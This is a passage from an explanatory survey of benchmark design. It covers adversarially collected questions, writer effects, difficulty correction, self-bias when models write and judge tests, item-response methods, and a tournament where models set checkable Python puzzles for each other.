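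On AdversarialQA, scores also fell as the target model got stronger, but they stayed further from the bottom of the scale, and stronger models generally still scored higher. Phang and colleagues are cautious about both collections because only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as targets in them.

Each explanation therefore applies to a different comparison. A low score for the target or a closely related model probably understates its ability relative to other models. When unrelated models all score near chance, their ranking may be meaningless. Phang and colleagues advise against using the target's score to measure how hard an adversarial test is. They also consider combining several targets, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models, but the filter would still favour contested questions, as it did with every strong target.

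### Learning the task or the setter

Who writes the questions can matter even when there is no target model. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three ordinary datasets for which they knew who had written each question. A few people had written most of the questions, and one worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

When each question included a code identifying its writer, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Its rise from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five most productive writers with scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It was much worse at recognising writers on MNLI, which had 380 of them.

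Geva and colleagues removed all the questions by certain writers from the training data and tested BERT on those questions. They did this for five groups of less productive writers on OpenBookQA, and accuracy for each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on random questions. The results on the other two datasets were mixed.

Some writers might simply write harder questions. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data while keeping its total size the same. If the questions were just hard, a few examples should make little difference. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI. This is good evidence that BERT had lacked something specific to the writer, though that could be a favourite topic as well as a writing style.

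Nie and colleagues guarded against this in ANLI by reserving some writers for the test set. They describe the difference on those writers' items as negligible, but it looks larger when RoBERTa's scores before training on ANLI are considered. Training raised its score from 32.8% to 53.7% on the whole test, a gain of about 21 points, but only from 33.7% to 49.7% on the reserved writers' items, a gain of 16. The mix of rounds can't explain the gap, because RoBERTa gained nearly 20 points or more on each of the three rounds. A few points of its gain probably came from learning the habits of the writers in the training set.

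Clues in the wording may have mattered more. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa that was given only the worker's statement, without the passage. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the version given both. A statement-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions were difficult. It also means that most of what RoBERTa gained from the ANLI training data in those rounds could have come from patterns in how people phrase statements meant to fool a model.

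### Training on adversarial questions

If adversarial questions require more of the intended ability, training a model on them should help it answer other questions on the same task. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this in an experiment that randomly assigned workers to write reading questions against one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or with no model present. All the workers used the same pool of passages and had the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

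Training on adversarial questions helped mainly with other adversarial questions. RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on the three AdversarialQA sets after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the same number of ordinary ones. On 12 other datasets, ordinary training usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with it on nine of them, by more than ten points on six. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. One exception was DROP, whose writers had also tried to fool a model. Several models did better on it after adversarial training.

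The workers' questions had drifted towards the target's weak points. Workers writing against BERT asked fewer "when" and "who" questions, which BERT answered well, and more that required numerical reasoning. Numerical reasoning is a legitimate skill, but a test with more of it measures a different mix of reading comprehension skills. Bartolo and colleagues saw a similar drift when they trained RoBERTa on questions written against different targets. As the target got stronger, RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions fell from 80.0 to 75.1 to 72.1.

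Kaushik and colleagues also compared the questions that had fooled the target with a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written. The random sample usually made better training data. Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason, because selecting questions the target got wrong favours those with wrong keys, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) replied in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that one round was too few to judge the method. They collected 20 rounds of statements about ten passages in three ways: with no model, with a fixed target, and with a target they retrained after every round. At least three other workers checked each statement. The final test consisted of about 980 statements researchers had written without a model.

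For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements made the best training data. After 20 rounds, a model trained on statements written against the changing target made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary statements. A model trained on statements written against the fixed target fell in between. Wallace and colleagues explain that when the target learns from its failures, people have to look for new ones, which made their statements more varied.

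The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten passages, so they didn't measure transfer to new subjects, which is where Kaushik and colleagues found the losses. Three of the researchers also wrote roughly two-thirds of the test. But their comparison of fixed and retrained targets bears directly on benchmarks, because a test written against one fixed model is likely to exploit the same few weaknesses repeatedly, and retraining the target is one way to get a broader test.

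### Adversarial or simply harder

A lower score on an adversarial test may mean only that it has more hard questions. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose sorting the items into bins by difficulty. A model's score is then the sum over all bins of

share of the test's items in the bin × accuracy on the items in the bin.

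Suppose a model answers 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones correctly. It would score 75% on a test with 70% easy items and 50% on one with 20% easy items, though its ability is the same. If it scored 35% on the second test, difficulty would explain 25 points of the 40-point fall, and the other 15 would need another explanation.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this with small image classifiers. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of earlier models and grouped the images into five bins by difficulty. They then made harder tests by adding the most difficult images from the original collection. One network scored 69.1% on such a test. Reweighting the bins to match the original mix gave a predicted score of 76.4%, and the network's actual score on that mix was 76.7%.

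The method works only if items of equal difficulty are of the same kind in both tests. That was true here because the hard images came from the original collection. When the researchers also evened out the number of images per category, one prediction was off by nearly four points (78.8% predicted, 75.0% actual). Questions that people write to fool a model can differ from ordinary ones in far more ways. The method could therefore be used to test whether ANLI's items are merely harder, but this experiment doesn't show whether they are.

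Binning items by a panel's average error also can't distinguish a trick item from a demanding one if both have the same accuracy. Telling them apart requires comparing how different solvers do on them. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the models built on the same base model as the target fell in rank, which a general increase in difficulty wouldn't cause.

None of these experiments included a current language model. Their solvers had been trained for a single task, often on questions from the same source as the test. Most current models take a benchmark without such training, so the effects may not be the same size for them. The ranking on SSP-Bench's safety test hardly changed with different steering models, but those models weren't used to select the items, so that result doesn't test the choice of target. A direct repetition would run models from several companies on one pool of questions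 with checked keys, make a separate set of the questions each model fails, and test whether other models from the same company do unusually badly on that set.

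## Does a test written by a model favour that model?

A model may score well on its own test because the test is easy or because the model is strong. The setter effect is the part of the score that remains after accounting for both. Measuring it requires several models that each write a test and answer all the tests. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Solver | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C | Average |
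|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| C | 65% | 55% | 66% | 62% |
| Average | 72% | 62% | 67% | 67% |

If only ability and difficulty mattered, each score would equal the solver's average plus the test's average minus the overall average. Model A would score 72 + 72 − 67 = 77% on its own test, but it scores 81%. All three models score 4 points above this prediction on their own tests and 2 points below it on the others, so the setter effect is 6 points. Simply comparing B's score on its own test (66%) with its average on the other two (67.5%) would have missed this effect, because B wrote the hardest test.

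If only two models write tests and take them, their scores show only the sum of their advantages on their own tests. If A gains 12 points on its own test and B gains nothing, the scores can look the same as if each had gained 6. Adding models that wrote no test makes it possible to estimate each advantage separately, because their scores show how hard each test is for outsiders. BenchBench applied a rough correction of this kind and found little sign that models do better on items written by their own family.

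### Testing individual items

A small average effect can hide large effects on a few items. To look for these, analysts test for *differential item functioning*, a difference in success on an item between groups of solvers with equal ability. They add a term g to the two-parameter model for solvers related to the setter:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a(θ − b) + gR])).

Here R is 1 for the setter and its relatives and 0 for all other models. If θ = b and g = 0.8, related solvers succeed 69% of the time and others of equal ability 50%. The same g makes less difference on easy items. Where unrelated solvers succeed 88% of the time, related solvers of equal ability succeed 94% of the time.

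*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of these methods, calls the effect uniform if g is the same at every ability and non-uniform if g varies with ability. A hint that helps only the strongest models related to the setter would have a non-uniform effect.

Testing a single item takes many related solvers. Even if abilities were known exactly and unrelated solvers were unlimited, an analyst would need about 30 independent related solvers to bring the standard error of g down to 0.4, half the effect in the example. Few companies have 30 models that differ enough to count as independent, so most analysts can estimate only an average g over many items.

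The problem is more basic if one model wrote the whole test. Suppose g is 0.8 on every item and every a is 1. Raising the related solvers' abilities by 0.8 and setting every g to zero gives the same probabilities, so analysts can't tell from the answers whether those solvers are better or merely favoured. They need *anchor items*, which they have reason to believe work the same way for both groups.

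A biased anchor produces false findings. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items have no group effect and the other two have effects of 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who anchors on the item with the 0.8 effect will conclude that the three unbiased items are biased by −0.8 and will overestimate the favoured group's ability by 0.8. Without a known anchor, the analyst can assume that the median item is neutral, which gives the right answer here. That assumption is poorly suited to a test written by a single setter, whose habits may affect most of the items. The anchors should therefore be items written by people or unrelated models.

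Items can also favour a family of models that had no part in writing them. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) estimated how much each item in five existing benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, favoured Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi models, after allowing for many separate abilities. They also split the models into two groups with no uploader in common and estimated the effects separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, so the effects were partly repeatable, but no family had an advantage on every benchmark.

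Zheng and Yang then kept only the half of the items with the smallest family effects. Overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Keeping a random half of the items instead made 11% to 25% of them swap. Anyone who finds a family effect on a model's own items should therefore check that it is larger than the same family's effect on other setters' items.

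### SILENCER

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests and answer them, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared each model's accuracy with the mean accuracy of a panel, which had 16 models in the main experiments, including the seven setters:

self-bias = (model's accuracy ÷ panel's mean accuracy on the model's own test) − (the same ratio on a human-written test).

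If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the panel averages 60%, its score is 1.10 times the panel average. If it scores 50% on the human test, where the panel also averages 50%, that ratio is 1.00. The model's self-bias is the difference, 0.10. In a first comparison, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The formula only partly corrects for difficulty. Suppose a strong model scores 70% on a human test where the panel averages 50%. If the panel averages 80% on the strong model's own, easier test, the logistic model predicts a score of about 90% for the strong model. Its ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.13, so the formula gives a self-bias of −0.27 even though there is no setter effect. For a weak model, the error would go in the other direction.

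Memorised questions distort the measure too. Some models had negative values on nearly every generated test, and a contamination check suggested that the human benchmark was in their training data. Their scores on that benchmark were too high, which made their results on the generated tests look poor by comparison.

Yuan and colleagues identified three sources of self-bias and tested each separately, with OpenAI's o3-mini standing in for human writers where necessary:

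| Source | Test | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The model writes the keys for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | o3-mini rewords and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | The model rewords human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but wrong keys clearly matter most. A setter that makes a mistake in the key may make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the grader then marks its wrong answer correct. o3-mini classified about 12% of the original keys as wrong.

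Yuan and colleagues also prove that models in a group agree with their own keys, on average, at least as often as with keys from the whole group. Suppose one model answers X 70% of the time and Y 30%, and another does the reverse. Each matches its own earlier answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but the other's only 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The result doesn't always hold for an individual model, because one that gives varying answers may agree more often with a consistent model than with itself.

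If wrong answer keys are the main cause of self-bias, the bias should be much smaller when software can check the keys. That fits the lack of a same-lab advantage in the puzzle tournament, where software checked every setter's answer.

SILENCER addresses each source of bias. The setters combine their lists of topics, another randomly chosen setter rewords each question, and the original setter reconsiders its answer key after seeing the others' answers. SILENCER then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the combined result.

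Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging the tests. In mathematics, the three repairs to individual items lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and using adjusted weights lowered it to 0.014.

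Dilution accounts for much of this. In a merged test by seven setters, each model wrote only a seventh of the items, so an advantage of 0.100 on its own items becomes about 0.014 overall. The advantage on those items remains, and it would be diluted less if several of the setters came from one company. Still, merging protects a builder who can't identify the source of the bias, and the whole procedure used only about 30% more tokens.

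### Writing the questions and judging the answers

Some tests have no answer key, so a model also has to judge the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the roles of test writer and judge, mainly using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three translated them into English.

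The researchers measured bias as a model's rank under its own benchmark minus its average rank under the other two models' benchmarks. The best rank is 1, so a negative number means a model's own benchmark favours it. They isolated the bias from writing the test by scoring the translations with an independent program, and the bias from judging the translations by using texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
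|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both, each ranked itself first on average over the four languages. For example, Claude's benchmark gave average ranks of 1.12 to Claude, 1.46 to Gemini and 1.51 to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1's benchmark put Claude last.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, the combined bias was larger than the bias from writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it was smaller than the bias from judging alone. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the judging test used different texts, but they don't support adding the two effects together.

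Bias in judging also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated little or no self-preference for GPT, Claude and Mistral models on most criteria, and found that Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own answers unusually harshly. A benchmark with fixed answer keys avoids bias in judging, so the relevant row is the one for writing.

That bias seems to come partly from repetitive texts. Each model's texts were more like each other than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts degenerated into repeated phrases. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. Gemini was therefore slightly better at repairing its own mistakes, which has little to do with knowing Bemba.

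Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 least varied and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara. With the more varied texts, the bias from writing the test shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to about zero for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, the improvement was smaller for Claude and negligible for GPT-4.1, and Claude's bias was still −0.60.

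The effect was much weaker when the models wrote in English. Translating from English into Bemba or Aymara gave biases of at most 0.15 in either direction. Open-ended questions in English gave almost no bias for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1's value was about −0.2. These results are encouraging for English benchmarks, but they come from only three models. The measure also uses the other two models' rankings as the truth, so it shows how far a model's ranking of itself differs from theirs, not how wrong it is.

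### When the setter is also the target

None of these tests kept only the questions that a target model failed. In an adversarial benchmark, the setter's habits may raise its score, while the selection lowers the target's. If different models play these roles, an analyst can give each effect its own term:

log odds of success = a(θ − b) + gR + hT.

R is 1 for solvers related to the setter, and T is 1 for solvers related to the target. The selection makes h negative. If one model is both setter and target, R and T are always equal, so we can estimate only the sum g + h from the answers. A test with g = 0.8 and h = −0.8 would show no effect, even though the setter's habits and the selection both distort the scores.

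Suppose a model, the setter, writes 1,000 sound items and solves 69% of them, while an unrelated model of equal ability solves 50%. The builder keeps only the 310 items the setter failed. If half of those failures were bad luck, the setter can never solve 155 of the 310 items and solves each of the others about 82% of the time, so it would score about 41% on a second attempt. The unrelated model would still score 50% if its failures were independent of the setter's. This selection has turned the setter's 19-point advantage into a 9-point disadvantage.

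Wrong keys also have a different effect when the setter is its own target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the setter repeats 60 of those errors when it takes the test. Its answers match the keys on those 60 items, so the builder discards them and only 40 items with wrong keys remain. A different target that made none of the setter's mistakes would leave all 100. If each target fails 279 of the 900 sound items, items with wrong keys make up 13% of the first collection and 26% of the second. The 40 wrong keys left in the first collection count against the setter, which reverses the main source of self-bias in SILENCER.

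*AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a less extreme case, a set of programming problems that only DeepSeek models wrote and checked. Removing easy problems hurt a smaller Qwen model more than it hurt the DeepSeek models. Checking by DeepSeek-R1 helped R1 itself, but it helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3, which had written the code. The paper suggests that DeepSeek models probably have a small net advantage, but this is a judgement rather than an estimate of g and h.

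A builder can separate the setter effect from the selection effect by saving every item the setter writes, including those the target solves. The setter effect is the gap between related and unrelated solvers on the full set, compared with their gap on anchor items. The selection effect is the change in that gap on the selected items. The target must answer the selected items again because it may have failed some of them by chance on the first trial.

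### Groups of items that one ability score hides

The tests so far require the analyst to decide in advance which solvers are related. Other methods look for groups in the response matrix itself. The *multidimensional model* gives each solver several abilities:

log odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d.

Each a sets how much an item depends on one ability, and d sets how easy the item is. If a test needs both arithmetic and careful reading, a model that is better at arithmetic can get the same score as one that is better at reading.

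Wallin and Huang warn that leaving a relevant ability out of the analysis can produce what looks like differential item functioning. Suppose models related to the setter are 0.8 better at careful reading, and an item has a₂ = 1. An analyst who measured only arithmetic would find g = 0.8, the same result as if the setter's habits had favoured those models.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a *latent-space model*, which places solvers and items on the same map:

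log odds of success = θ − b − distance between solver and item.

If θ − b = 1, a solver at distance 0.2 succeeds 69% of the time and one at distance 1 succeeds 50% of the time. The program estimates the positions from right and wrong answers alone, so nobody has to label the solvers or items first.

The map covered 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Items in the same task often formed separate groups according to their correct answer. In Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, and another did the reverse. Models that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern, and their accuracy of about 50% would conceal it.

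Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to favour particular answers. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Removing the estimated gain or loss moved Phi-3 from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models using option letters and again using the full text of the options. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for letter preferences lowered its correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. The map can therefore show that a score mixes several things, but an analyst has to decide which of them the score should include.

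An analyst could look for setter effects by putting items by several setters on one map and colouring them by setter. If one company's items lay unusually close to its own models, that would be a reason to test them with the term g.

### A cluster can be a real skill

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show how a group of sound items can look faulty. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. For 134 of the models, they estimated an ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns among the estimates. Three underlying abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance, while a single ability explained only 47%.

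Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily models refused requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlated negatively with both, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more tended to do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard.

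When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one ability directly to all the items, the items from OR-Bench-Hard had negative weights on average. A benchmark builder who took negative weights as a sign of wrong answer keys might have deleted much of OR-Bench-Hard, although it measures something users care about. Averaging the scores would also be misleading, because a model could gain on one test by refusing more and lose the same amount on another.

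The number of abilities is less certain than the 77% suggests. In the fit to individual items, adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, a third helped less and a fourth helped little. Two abilities scored best on one standard criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion, and describe the abilities' names as summaries of the patterns, not validated constructs.

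A cluster that matches a setter is open to the same doubt. A company may train its models heavily on a branch of mathematics, and those models may write more questions on it and answer them better. Their advantage would come from real knowledge, even if a general mathematics test gave that branch too much weight. Zheng and Yang couldn't rule out that such differences in skill caused their family effects. They had two language models label the items without telling them which ones favoured a family, and no broad feature of the content explained the effects.

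Changing the testing method can show that part of a cluster is a quirk of that method. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the prompts the same but scored the option letters instead of the option text. Items then grouped more strongly by their correct answer, so some of the grouping came from the scoring and not from the models' reasoning.

To test for a suspected setter effect, people or an unrelated model can write new items on the same topics, with checked answer keys. Suppose models related to the setter lead equally able solvers by 19 points on the original items. If they still lead by 17 points on the new ones, most of the lead comes from skill in those topics. If the lead falls to 2 points, most of it came from the way the setter wrote its items or answer keys.

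## Contests in which models set problems for each other

In a contest, every model writes questions and answers its rivals' questions, which gives analysts the mix of setters and solvers they need to estimate setter effects. If the questions are code, the organisers can grade answers by running the code instead of trusting an answer key written by a model. The Token Games, the puzzle tournament that supplied the opening examples, uses this method.

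### How a duel works

A duel between two models has 14 rounds, and the models take turns as setter. Each round has four steps:

1. The setter, which can see the earlier rounds, writes a Python function that returns true or false. It also gives a sample solution and private notes.
2. The software runs the function on the sample solution. If the result isn't true, the opponent scores a point and the round ends.
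3. The opponent receives only the function and proposes an input.
4. The software runs the function on that input. If the result is true, nobody scores. Otherwise the setter scores a point.

A setter scores only if it has a working answer to its own puzzle and its opponent fails to solve it. Henniger and Poesia held 918 duels among 18 entrants, six for every pair. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each entered twice, the second time at a low reasoning setting.

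The results became Elo ratings, as in chess. If A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, A's expected score against B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

This has the same shape as the one-parameter item curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Single duels are noisy. Each pairing took place three times, with the same model going first each time, and all three results agreed in only 61% of pairings. In 18% of pairings, each model won at least once.

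### What the checking program removes

Setters wrote 12,852 puzzles, and 3,621 of their sample solutions (28%) failed the check. Some errors would have been very hard for a reader to spot. GPT-5.5 wrote a sound puzzle about an elliptic curve but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it wrote from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the theory behind a problem that Pierre de Fermat posed in 1657 but made a mistake in a long multiplication. xAI's Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that no input could solve, because Python stops with an error when it divides by zero.

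Opponents failed 2,090 of the valid puzzles. If a benchmark builder had copied the sample solutions into an answer key without running them, and kept every puzzle that the opponent missed, the collection would have held 5,711 puzzles, 63% of them with a wrong answer in the key. This assumes that no opponent repeated a setter's mistake.

A checking program prevents two other kinds of flaw. The function has only one meaning, so solvers can't reasonably disagree about what the question means. Any input that satisfies the function counts, so a puzzle can have several correct answers without penalising anyone. But the method works only for problems whose answers a program can check.

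Trick questions pass the check because their answers are correct. In one puzzle by Gemini 3 Flash, the solver must find a negative whole number whose hash, a number that Python uses to look up values, is twice the number itself. Python normally uses a small whole number as its own hash, but it reserves −1 to signal an error, so the hash of −1 is −2. The puzzle is sound and −1 is the only answer, but as a test of reasoning it is a trick item because it depends mainly on a detail of how Python works.

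### Does the difficulty depend on the opponent?

A setter can use earlier rounds to look for its opponent's weak points, and the puzzles got harder during a duel. Opponents failed 16% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 26% in the last. Henniger and Poesia tested whether the puzzles were hard for other models too by giving them to three solvers outside the duels: Qwen3.8 27B, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and GPT-5.4 Nano.

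Ordering the setters by puzzle difficulty gave similar results for these solvers and the opponents. The rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.98 for individual solvers and 0.99 for their average. The three together solved 96% of the puzzles by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 23% of those by GPT-5.4. Of the three, only Grok 4 Fast Reasoning had competed in the tournament, so it wasn't a complete outsider.

The correlation is across 18 setters, not individual puzzles, so a setter's average might still have matched if some of its puzzles exploited one opponent and others were hard for everyone. Each puzzle has answers from at most five solvers (the opponent, the three extra solvers and the setter itself), too few to fit an item curve.

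Solvers from the setter's laboratory had no clear advantage. Their odds of solving a puzzle were 1.03 times those of other solvers (p = 0.87), which would add about half a percentage point to the average success rate of 77%. But if the p-value comes from a standard test, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so an advantage of about six points is still possible.

The outside solvers' results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 Nano's odds of success were about 1.25 times those of Qwen3.8 27B on puzzles by OpenAI models, and about 1.28 times on all other puzzles. If OpenAI's setters had favoured OpenAI's solvers, the first ratio should have been higher than the second.

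No model duels itself, so the laboratory comparison can't detect an advantage on a model's own puzzles. In a separate run, each setter tried its own valid puzzles again without its notes. For 95% of them, at least one of the setter and the opponent found the solution, which is good evidence that most didn't require knowledge of how the setter had built them. However, the opponent had failed to solve about 1,600 of these puzzles, and they count as solved only because the setter succeeded on its second attempt. These could include puzzles that depended on the setter's own habits.

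GPT-5.5 solved 96% of its own puzzles, while its opponents solved only 58% of them. General ability probably explains most of that gap, because GPT-5.5 also solved 98% of the valid puzzles that other models set for it. GPT-5.4 solved only 83% of its own puzzles, and 15% of them were solved by neither it nor its opponents.

### Signature topics

Setters had recognisable habits. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 puzzles on elliptic curves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 11 in lambda calculus. Gemini 3 Flash used circular rotation, which moves characters from one end of a string to the other, 16 times as often as the average setter. GPT-4o favoured case-insensitive comparisons, and opponents solved all but one of its valid puzzles.

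Each signature topic makes up a small part of a setter's puzzles. The 27 elliptic-curve puzzles were less than 4% of GPT-5.5's total, so they could have affected its overall results only slightly, even if no rival could solve them. But a setter may also construct puzzles in similar ways across many subjects, which the tags would not show because they record only subject matter.

Cryptography was common among setters whose puzzles were hard. GPT-5.5 at its low setting often used code that scrambles data like a hash, and GPT-5.4 mini often used ciphers. Puzzles on cryptography, byte manipulation, and HMACs (hashes computed with a secret key) had the lowest success rates in the tournament. A cryptographic hash turns data into a fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse except by guessing, so it is an easy way to hide an answer.

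### Reasoning, recall or calculation

What these puzzles measure depends on the solver's tools. In the tournament's prompts, the solver gets a function and has to find a value, with no mention of tools. Henniger and Poesia don't state outright that tools were off, but the sample solutions suggest it. More than a quarter of them failed, and a setter that could run Python would presumably have tested its solution first.

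The checker did provide one indirect tool, because it accepted any Python expression as an answer and calculated the value itself. Claude Opus 4.8 used this when it set the puzzle about perfect squares, giving a short program as its sample solution instead of working out the number. A solver could, in principle, have answered DeepSeek's fifth-power puzzle with an expression that searches every number below 1,022,117. Noticing this option takes test-wiseness but no number theory.

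A Python interpreter would help far more with some puzzles than with others:

| Puzzle | Without tools | With a Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Find a number whose fifth power leaves a given remainder when divided by 1,022,117 | Number theory and long multiplication | Try about a million numbers |
| Print the letter Z 1,000 times with at most 50 characters of Brainfuck, a language with eight commands | Plan nested loops and keep track of the memory | Make the same plan, then test it |
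| Find the 24-letter password that gives a stated result after thousands of rounds of hashing | Recognise a published example | Recognise it or try common passwords |

GPT-5.5 wrote the password puzzle and hid the letters in the exponents of a huge product of primes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the hash from an internet standard, where the password is "passwordPASSWORDpassword", and encoded it correctly. Thousands of rounds of hashing are impractical to work through by hand, so the solution needed recall and careful decoding. The setter can hardly calculate such a hash without tools either, and GPT-5.5 took this one from published data, as it did in its Bitcoin puzzle.

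The two GPT-5.5 entries show how much written working matters. The model produced about 8,900 tokens per reply at the normal setting and about 1,150 at the low setting. It solved 98% of its opponents' valid puzzles at the normal setting and 89% at the low one. When it set puzzles, its sample solution was faulty 10% of the time at the normal setting and 66% at the low one. Its knowledge was the same at both settings, so the difference came from the extra working. Some of that working was probably planning and some was arithmetic, but these figures don't distinguish the two.

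The tournament therefore measures a mixture of reasoning, recall and long calculation. Rerunning the puzzles with a Python interpreter available to the solvers would help separate these. If success on a puzzle rose sharply, the puzzle mainly tested calculation. If success hardly changed, the solvers had probably lacked an idea or a piece of knowledge.

### A trick that catches every solver

Solvers can agree closely on which setters' puzzles are hardest even when tricks cause the difficulty. Suppose every solver answers 90% of ordinary puzzles and 10% of trick puzzles. If four setters use tricks in none, a quarter, half and three-quarters of their puzzles, every solver will solve 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the four sets. All solvers will rank the setters identically, even though the setters differ only in their use of tricks. The correlation of 0.99 shows that the difficulty wasn't specific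 to the opponents, but it doesn't show what caused the difficulty.

Results on other benchmarks give a different kind of evidence, because their questions come from elsewhere. The table shows rank correlations for the overall Elo rating and for a rating based only on solving:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Overall rating | Solver rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
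| GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| TextQuests (text adventure games) | 14 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The correlations should have been much lower if solvers had succeeded mainly by spotting tricks and that skill had little to do with ability. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation between the overall rating and Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.26 to 0.91. The entrants were also far enough apart to be easy to rank, with GPT-4o solving 21% of valid puzzles and GPT-5.4 solving 99%.

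The choice of models can change the result considerably. In an earlier version of the tournament with ten models, the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was 0.36. It rose to 0.58 without GPT-5.2, which ranked third on the exam but gave faulty sample solutions to 98% of its own puzzles.

These correlations also can't reveal a trick that fools every solver. Such a trick lowers every solver's score by a similar amount, so their order stays the same. But it raises the setter's score, and scores for setting problems largely decided the overall ranking. On four of the five benchmarks, a rating based only on setting had the same correlation as the overall rating, to three decimal places. Strong models may have written harder problems or better tricks, and either would produce the correlation.

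### SKATE

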